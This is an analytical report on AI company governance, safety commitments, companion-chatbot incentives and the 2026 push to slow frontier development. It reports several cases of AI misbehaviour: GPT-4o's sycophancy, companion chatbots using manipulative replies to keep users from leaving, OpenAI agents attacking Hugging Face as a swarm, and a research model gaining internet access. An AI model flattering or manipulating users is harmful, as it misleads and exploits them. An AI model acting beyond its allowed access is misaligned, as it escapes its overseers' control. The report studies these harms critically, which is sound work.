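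### The safety promise that Anthropic loosened

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth issued his deadline, Anthropic gave up a promise that could have cost it far more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger protections for more capable models, much as biology laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. If a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have strong protections against its theft and misuse. If it couldn't provide them in time, it had promised to stop training more powerful models until it could.

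Anthropic had already made a smaller change in May 2025. Days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the third level of protection, it narrowed the security requirement for that level. The company no longer had to be able to stop theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Few people would have noticed a difference in the product.

The 2026 version dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead.

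His argument fits the earlier example of two competing companies, but every competitor can make it. Suppose two companies are almost level and each believes the other is slightly ahead. Under Anthropic's new condition, neither would have to delay, however dangerous both thought their models were. The argument better supports pausing together, which Amodei and other chief executives argued for later that year.

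Comparing the likely costs of the two decisions makes them easier to reconcile. Turning down the Pentagon risked a contract worth just over 1% of a year's revenue, although the eventual cost was higher. In the earlier example of a company with $60 billion in revenue, each month's delay of a new model cost $300 million in profit. A frontier developer that paused training for a long time could lose its place among the leaders and the investment that depends on it.

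### Scores for voluntary commitments

A few famous cases could mislead readers about how companies usually behave. The best systematic evidence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025 by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the US government. The promises included testing models internally and externally before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

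Wang and her colleagues turned the promises into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero shows only that a company published no evidence, as in UNESCO's disclosure study. An AI company has good reasons to keep its security measures secret, but it could let an independent auditor inspect them and publish the conclusion.

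The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on areas including their management of current harms, their safety frameworks and their plans for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five (xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies) received grades in the D range. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

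The institute's choice of questions favours companies that share its concerns about advanced AI. A reader who cares most about discrimination in hiring might rank the companies differently. The grades also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Still, all eight companies face strong competition, so the gap between the top three and the rest is useful evidence that competition leaves them some choice about how careful to be.

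### How ethical review loses its influence

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks for ethics suppression at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The paper distinguishes ethics suppression from ethics washing because the people involved may be sincere and the procedures real, and it describes five ways ethical review can lose its influence. Suppose a reviewer finds, ten days before launch, that a company's tutoring software sometimes gives pupils instructions for making poison gas.

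1. **Weak escalation.** The reviewer can advise against the launch but has no power to stop it, and no direct way to reach someone who does.
2. **Compressed time.** The company has cut the review from six weeks to two, so there is time to complete the forms but not to test a repair.
3. **Strategic priority.** Senior managers decide that matching a rival's launch matters more than the fault.
4. **Fragmentation.** The legal, security, policy and product teams each deal with part of the problem, and each expects another to make the decision.
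5. **Visibility without authority.** The company describes its ethics team in its annual report, although the software went on sale with the fault.

Google is Frimpong's main example of fragmentation. He cites the departures in 2020 and 2021 of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. Google fired Mitchell, but it says Gebru resigned, which she disputes. He emphasises OpenAI's rapid commercial growth and loss of safety researchers, and the priority Meta gave to spreading its Llama models. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, which had set up review procedures before the boom in generative AI.

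Frimpong acknowledges that he worked alone and used only public documents. He could see that a researcher had left, for instance, but not which launches she had tried to delay. A bigger problem is that he chose only companies with both strong competition and a documented controversy over ethics or governance. Without a company facing weak competition for comparison, he couldn't show that competition caused the controversies. Some of his evidence is also thin. One of the two works he cites on the misuse of Llama dates from 2018, five years before Meta released the first version.

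His five mechanisms are still plausible, and one OpenAI promise fits them well. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of very powerful AI. The team had prominent leaders and a public budget, but less than a year later its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

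Frimpong recommends giving reviewers the power to delay a launch, guaranteeing a minimum time for tests, and separating safety decisions from commercial ones. These measures would address the reviewer's problem in the example if managers could not overrule or replace her, which depends on who controls the company.

### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI's founders tried to keep investors from controlling it by starting it as a non-profit in 2015, so that it could work without needing to make a profit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful rival that came close to building AGI first. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. The non-profit controlled this company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Any further profit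 would go to the non-profit.

In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. The board had full legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless Altman returned. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

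In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control so that it could raise more money. Former employees and other non-profits objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, began to ask questions. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and completed the restructuring that October, removing the limits on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them. It owns about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft owns about 27%.

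The two attorneys general obtained some useful conditions. On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' income. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release. If the committee found a serious fault in a finished model, shareholders couldn't legally object that a two-month delay would cost them $600 million.

Critics reply that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would often supervise themselves. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research or AI safety.

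Wilfley and colleagues measured how OpenAI's language changed over the same years. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications from December 2015 to July 2025. They used a program to count words related to 75 concepts, and they read the texts that mentioned ethics. Only 16 of the 424 articles used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

| Mentions on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
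|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

The article that mentioned ethics most often announced a new compliance officer, and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. Seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety" used the word in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 17% of those the team checked, often ones written with outside academics.

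Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and neglected questions about justice, and they see significant ethics washing. The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. OpenAI rarely wrote about ethics on its website, even in its early years, so it did not abandon the word as it became more commercial. The totals also rose partly because it published more. How often a company uses the word "ethics" doesn't show whether it tests its models for racial bias, but its vocabulary is relevant to whom it hires and which complaints it takes seriously. A model that reliably follows its instructions could count as safe and still help an employer underpay its workers.

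### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's new company is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has been since its founding in 2021. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company significantly affects, and the stated purpose. The company must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years.

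The law does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. Suppose a model needs two more months of tests, and the delay would cost $600 million. The directors can choose to run the tests even if most shareholders disagree. They can also choose to release the model if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could defend. Courts give the directors of ordinary companies much of the same freedom, so the legal form matters most in special situations, such as a sale of the company for cash. An ordinary board usually has to seek the highest price in such a sale, while a public benefit corporation could prefer a more careful buyer.

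People harmed by a public benefit corporation cannot enforce its duty to balance their interests against profit. Only shareholders can sue over that duty, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. A patient injured by a badly tested diagnostic model would have to rely on ordinary liability law. A simple majority of the voting shares can also end the company's public benefit status unless the charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI gave up the status in 2024 without announcing the change.

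Anthropic added a further protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees own no shares in the company themselves and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but have no votes on its board. If investors demanded an early release, they would have to persuade directors they had not elected.

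The trustees do not run the company, and the directors they choose may also decide that speed is necessary. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman have focused on another weakness, which is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but for a long time it did not publish how large that majority had to be. Trustees who expect shareholders to overrule them might avoid the conflict.

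Recent events don't show clearly how much the Trust matters. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and loosened its safety policy in the same week, under the same structure. In his statement on the refusal, Amodei gave moral and technical reasons and did not mention the Trust. The structure may have made it easier for him to refuse, because shareholders had little power to punish him. But it did not require him to refuse or stop the company from dropping its promise to pause.

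### Whether going public changes this

If Anthropic or OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, anyone could buy its shares, and delays would be more visible. Suppose a listed AI company worth $500 billion postpones a model for two months, which costs it $600 million in profit and lowers its share price by 2%. Shareholders lose $10 billion on paper, including $1 billion lost by employees if they own a tenth of the company. Employees with shares to sell helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, and employees of a listed company can follow the value of their shares every day.

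A listing also makes it harder for a company to lie, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. A company that promised to test every model and then skipped the tests could face claims when the truth came out and its share price fell. It might respond by keeping its promises, or by making vaguer ones that are difficult to break, such as "We may delay releases where appropriate." Such lawsuits also compensate investors, not the people harmed by the model.

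Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance interests if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In the example, 2% would be $10 billion, so a church pension fund could bring a case that only the largest investors could have brought before the listing. A hedge fund that thought the company was spending too much on safety could also sue. Courts would probably defer to the directors in both cases.

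Companies in other industries have had mixed experience with such promises. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with a certificate of social responsibility from the non-profit B Lab. Two years later activist investors demanded higher profits, and Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut about a fifth of its staff. It then gave up the certificate, because keeping it would have meant becoming a public benefit corporation. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, did become one in 2021, while already listed, with almost all votes cast in favor. But Veeva was very profitable, and its shareholders had little reason to think the change would cost them money.

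The Trust might be safer after the company goes public. A few large investors in a private company can agree among themselves to remove it, while thousands of small shareholders, many of whom never vote, would struggle to form the very large majority required. This depends on who holds the voting shares, and on whether the charter measures that majority against all voting shares or only the votes cast.

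## Companion chatbots: when keeping users talking pays

Investors in a consumer app usually ask how many people use it, for how long, and how many come back. Those figures are a fair guide to whether a map app is useful, but a poor one for companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Someone may talk to a chatbot for three hours a day because it helps or because they have nobody else to talk to. Replika, Chai and Character.AI are well-known companion apps, but people also confide in general assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of the 2,028 British adults they surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through assistants such as ChatGPT.

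### How approval becomes flattery

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which grow with use. If an app charges $10 a month and loses a fifth of its subscribers each month, the average subscriber stays five months and pays $50. A friendlier model that cuts the monthly loss to 16% would raise the average stay to six and a quarter months and the average payment to $62.50, a 25% increase.

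Developers shape how a model talks partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a message, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Developers can measure what users like directly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

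Suppose a woman has stopped speaking to her sister over a forgotten birthday and asks a chatbot whether she was right. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. The candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.6 if approval makes up 20% of the total score, but the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 7 if approval makes up half. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than 40%, so a developer can produce a flattering chatbot without intending to.

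### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025 and described it in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

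OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the users' approval, and it chose to release the update. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users seem happy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

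OpenAI doesn't mention commercial pressure in its account of the mistake, which could have happened without it. The evidence that users liked the model was also evidence that it would sell. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky. But a thumbs-down often points to a real error, so ignoring the buttons would also discard useful information.

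The quick withdrawal suggests that flattery can be bad for business when it is crude enough for users to laugh at. Milder flattery may be safer. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. So many people complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

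In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. Compared with the critical version, the flattering one raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about 25%, lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10%, and raised their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 13%. The sister in the earlier example would lose an apology because of a product she never used, which makes the harm an externality.

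The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people more apologetic. It also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether participants later made up. In another of the team's experiments, people trusted the same advice less when they believed it came from AI, yet it influenced them just as much. Laws that rely on telling users they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

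### Replies to a goodbye

A companion app can also increase use by making it harder to end a conversation. To find out how common this is, De Freitas and his colleagues had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

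Flourish is a public benefit corporation, but its revenue model may better explain why it avoided these tactics, since it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. The audit cannot show whether the other companies wrote the tactics deliberately or whether their models learned them from romantic fiction or users' reactions. The effect on a user trying to end a chat is the same either way, though a court might consider whether the company intended it.

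The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
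| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Protests that it has not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. By these averages, the most effective reply produced almost 16 times as many messages as a plain goodbye but only about six times as much extra time. Curiosity and anger explained much of the increase, and enjoyment explained none. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

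In a last experiment, the manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and think the company legally liable, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Some manipulation therefore probably loses the company money. But a company that tests different replies could drop the begging ones and keep the teaser about one more thing, which kept people chatting longest and provoked very few complaints.

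### Whether companion chatbots help lonely people

The companies' best defence is that their products comfort people who have nobody else. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes went from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point loneliness scale. Those who talked to another person improved by about as much, from 38.4 to 31.3, while those who did nothing became lonelier. Each group had only around 50 people, but in a larger study a companion also reduced loneliness over a week. The benefit was temporary and greatest for the loneliest users, according to Sasin's business school summary of the research, which has the same title.

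A newer trial was less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports on a two-week study of 296 first-term university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day became less lonely. Those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better on loneliness than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, although the chatbot eased their bad moods. The researchers point out that students have many chances to meet people, so an isolated elderly person might benefit more.

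*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. People who used ChatGPT most each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

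The trial also suggests that features that keep people talking longer are not necessarily bad for them. Users spent the most time with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who used the expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed.

Kirk and her colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by varying the chatbot's friendliness directly. They adjusted the internals of an open model to make it act more or less as if it wanted a relationship, then had people talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, users rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the friendlier versions reported more sadness when conversations ended,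 and that difference grew over the month. Four weeks of conversation did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. A developer that compares two versions over a few days would therefore tend to choose a friendlier model than its users will want after a month.

The longest study so far, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up an intense or intimate relationship with chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The effects were small, and people may instead have turned to chatbots more because their social lives were shrinking.

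On this evidence, talking to a chatbot can make a lonely person feel better for a while, but lasting benefits are doubtful. A company that earns money when people use its chatbot has little reason to provide them. If the chatbot persuaded a lonely man to join a choir and he made friends there, he might cancel his subscription.

### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its two founders. Character.AI offered its condolences and pointed to safety measures it had added, while Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. A year later Character.AI announced it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

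Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The settlements also covered families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

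Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders that same month. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that Character.AI marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the allegations. A fuller version of the complaint became public in October. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour described in the complaint and could not. This may mean that the newer safeguards work.

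OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT, which it did not sell as a companion. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They later alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI denied causing his death. In court papers, it said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. It also introduced parental controls.

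More families have sued since then. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further cases against OpenAI that October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Meta's rules, a federal inquiry and California's law

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though they set limits on sexual content. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters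 while it developed a version with parental controls.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children. The inquiry does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The commission's comparable study of social media and video companies took almost four years to produce a report. At that pace, its findings on chatbots would appear in 2029, although it could bring cases sooner.

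California acted faster, and its companion chatbot law has applied since January 2026. An operator must tell users they are talking to AI if they could reasonably believe otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. When it knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state on how they handle suicide risk. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 50,000 injured teenagers each proved one violation, the company would owe at least $50 million.

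An earlier draft of California's law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore requires a reminder to stop but still allows companies to design chatbots that make users want to continue. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of serious harm, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

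### How liability turns harm into a cost

A lawsuit affects a company much as a regulator's expected penalty does, except that victims bring the case and receive the money. Suppose a feature that makes a chatbot harder to leave earns $20 million a year and contributes to an average of two serious injuries a year, and a court would award $15 million for each injury. If victims always won, the company would lose $10 million a year by keeping the feature. If they won one case in three, the expected cost would be $10 million a year and the feature would still be profitable.

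To win a lawsuit, a family has to prove that the product played a substantial part in the injury. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not liable, and a company can usually point to earlier depression or trouble at school as other possible causes. The research gives families limited help, because most of the experiments recruited adults, and an average effect across hundreds of people cannot establish what caused one teenager's death. But these families often have a written record of the chatbot's messages to the victim, which plaintiffs in other product cases lack.

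Free-speech law may also protect the companies. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the Florida judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. She also let claims that the app was a defective product proceed. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Even if another court did treat chatbot output as speech, rules about age checks or breaks would probably be easier to defend than a rule about which opinions a chatbot may endorse.

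Insurance can turn a possible loss into a regular bill. If an insurer charged a companion app an extra $2 million a year for lacking age checks, and the checks cost $1 million, adding them would save money even in a year without a lawsuit. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Without insurance, a rich company has a stronger reason to be careful because it would pay every claim itself, but a poor one might go bankrupt and leave its victims with little.

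Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If a court found 100,000 wilful violations in the Kentucky case, the penalty would be $200 million, which a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, but much of that money went to shareholders. Kentucky is suing the founders personally to try to reach some of the people who profited.

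The bankruptcy also threatens the safeguards. Forty attorneys general told the court that Character.AI had restricted minors' access voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse this, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also want protection for users' private conversations, some of which concern mental health. By late November, states were trying to stop the company from selling these chat histories, which officials say would include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). A bankruptcy sale is meant to raise money for creditors, so the intimacy that made the app profitable could now increase the price of its records.

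### The standards that were already there

Most of these harms fell within standards that governments or companies had already accepted. In 2021, UNESCO's Recommendation asked governments to promote research into how long-term interaction with AI affects children, but this request placed no duty on companies. Any developer could foresee that a lonely teenager would confide in a companion chatbot, but the OECD's safety principle leaves developers to judge which risks are unreasonable. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is binding, but it applies only to AI that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It probably wouldn't cover a teaser that keeps someone talking for an extra 80 seconds, even if this happened every night.

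Companies' own rules applied more directly to their chatbots, but Meta's permitted some of the harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. But OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, not whether it flattered them, so its testers had only their impressions to weigh against favorable results.

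Closing that gap would take fairly little work. Cheng and colleagues have published a way to count how often a model endorses bad behaviour, and they suggest that regulators could require audits of this kind before a model is released. Someone would still have to choose an acceptable score and hold back any model that missed it, even one that users preferred.

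## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down together

A company that holds back a model its users like may lose those users to a rival. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about a larger version of this problem, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

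### From a staff letter to proposals for Congress

The signatories were mainly worried about AI systems that do AI research. If each model helps to build the next, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, the race dynamic described earlier. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

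OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count quoted by Mowshowitz found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Staff of Elon Musk's xAI were missing from the signatories. Those who signed were a small minority at each company, but many employees of AI companies own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, it would close immediately.

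In February, Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause, and in June it called for a way for all the leading developers to pause together. Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must now improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group, which convinced him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

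Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now.

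The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive supported him too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it could lose sales in a slowdown.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls one of the proposals a "speed limit". Amodei still considers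 a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

The wait is unusually specific, since even the EU AI Act sets no minimum period for testing. Suppose a developer needs four months to build each generation of models and uses each one immediately to build the next. It would produce three generations a year, or fewer than two with a three-month wait after each. The actual effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. The wait applies to research inside the company, so delaying a model's sale would require a separate rule.

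### Whether one company can slow down alone

Companies say that if they slowed down alone, they would lose customers, staff and investment to their rivals and achieve nothing. Anthropic has argued that if one developer pauses, another will take the lead, and the world will still have no better way of deciding what is safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China.

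OpenAI's pauses partly test both reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, a pause it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. It had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyber attacks. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing down a model because of such a danger.

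OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its monitoring systems use roughly 20% as much computing as the work they monitor, so monitoring $1 billion of that work would cost about $200 million. The second pause came soon afterwards, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

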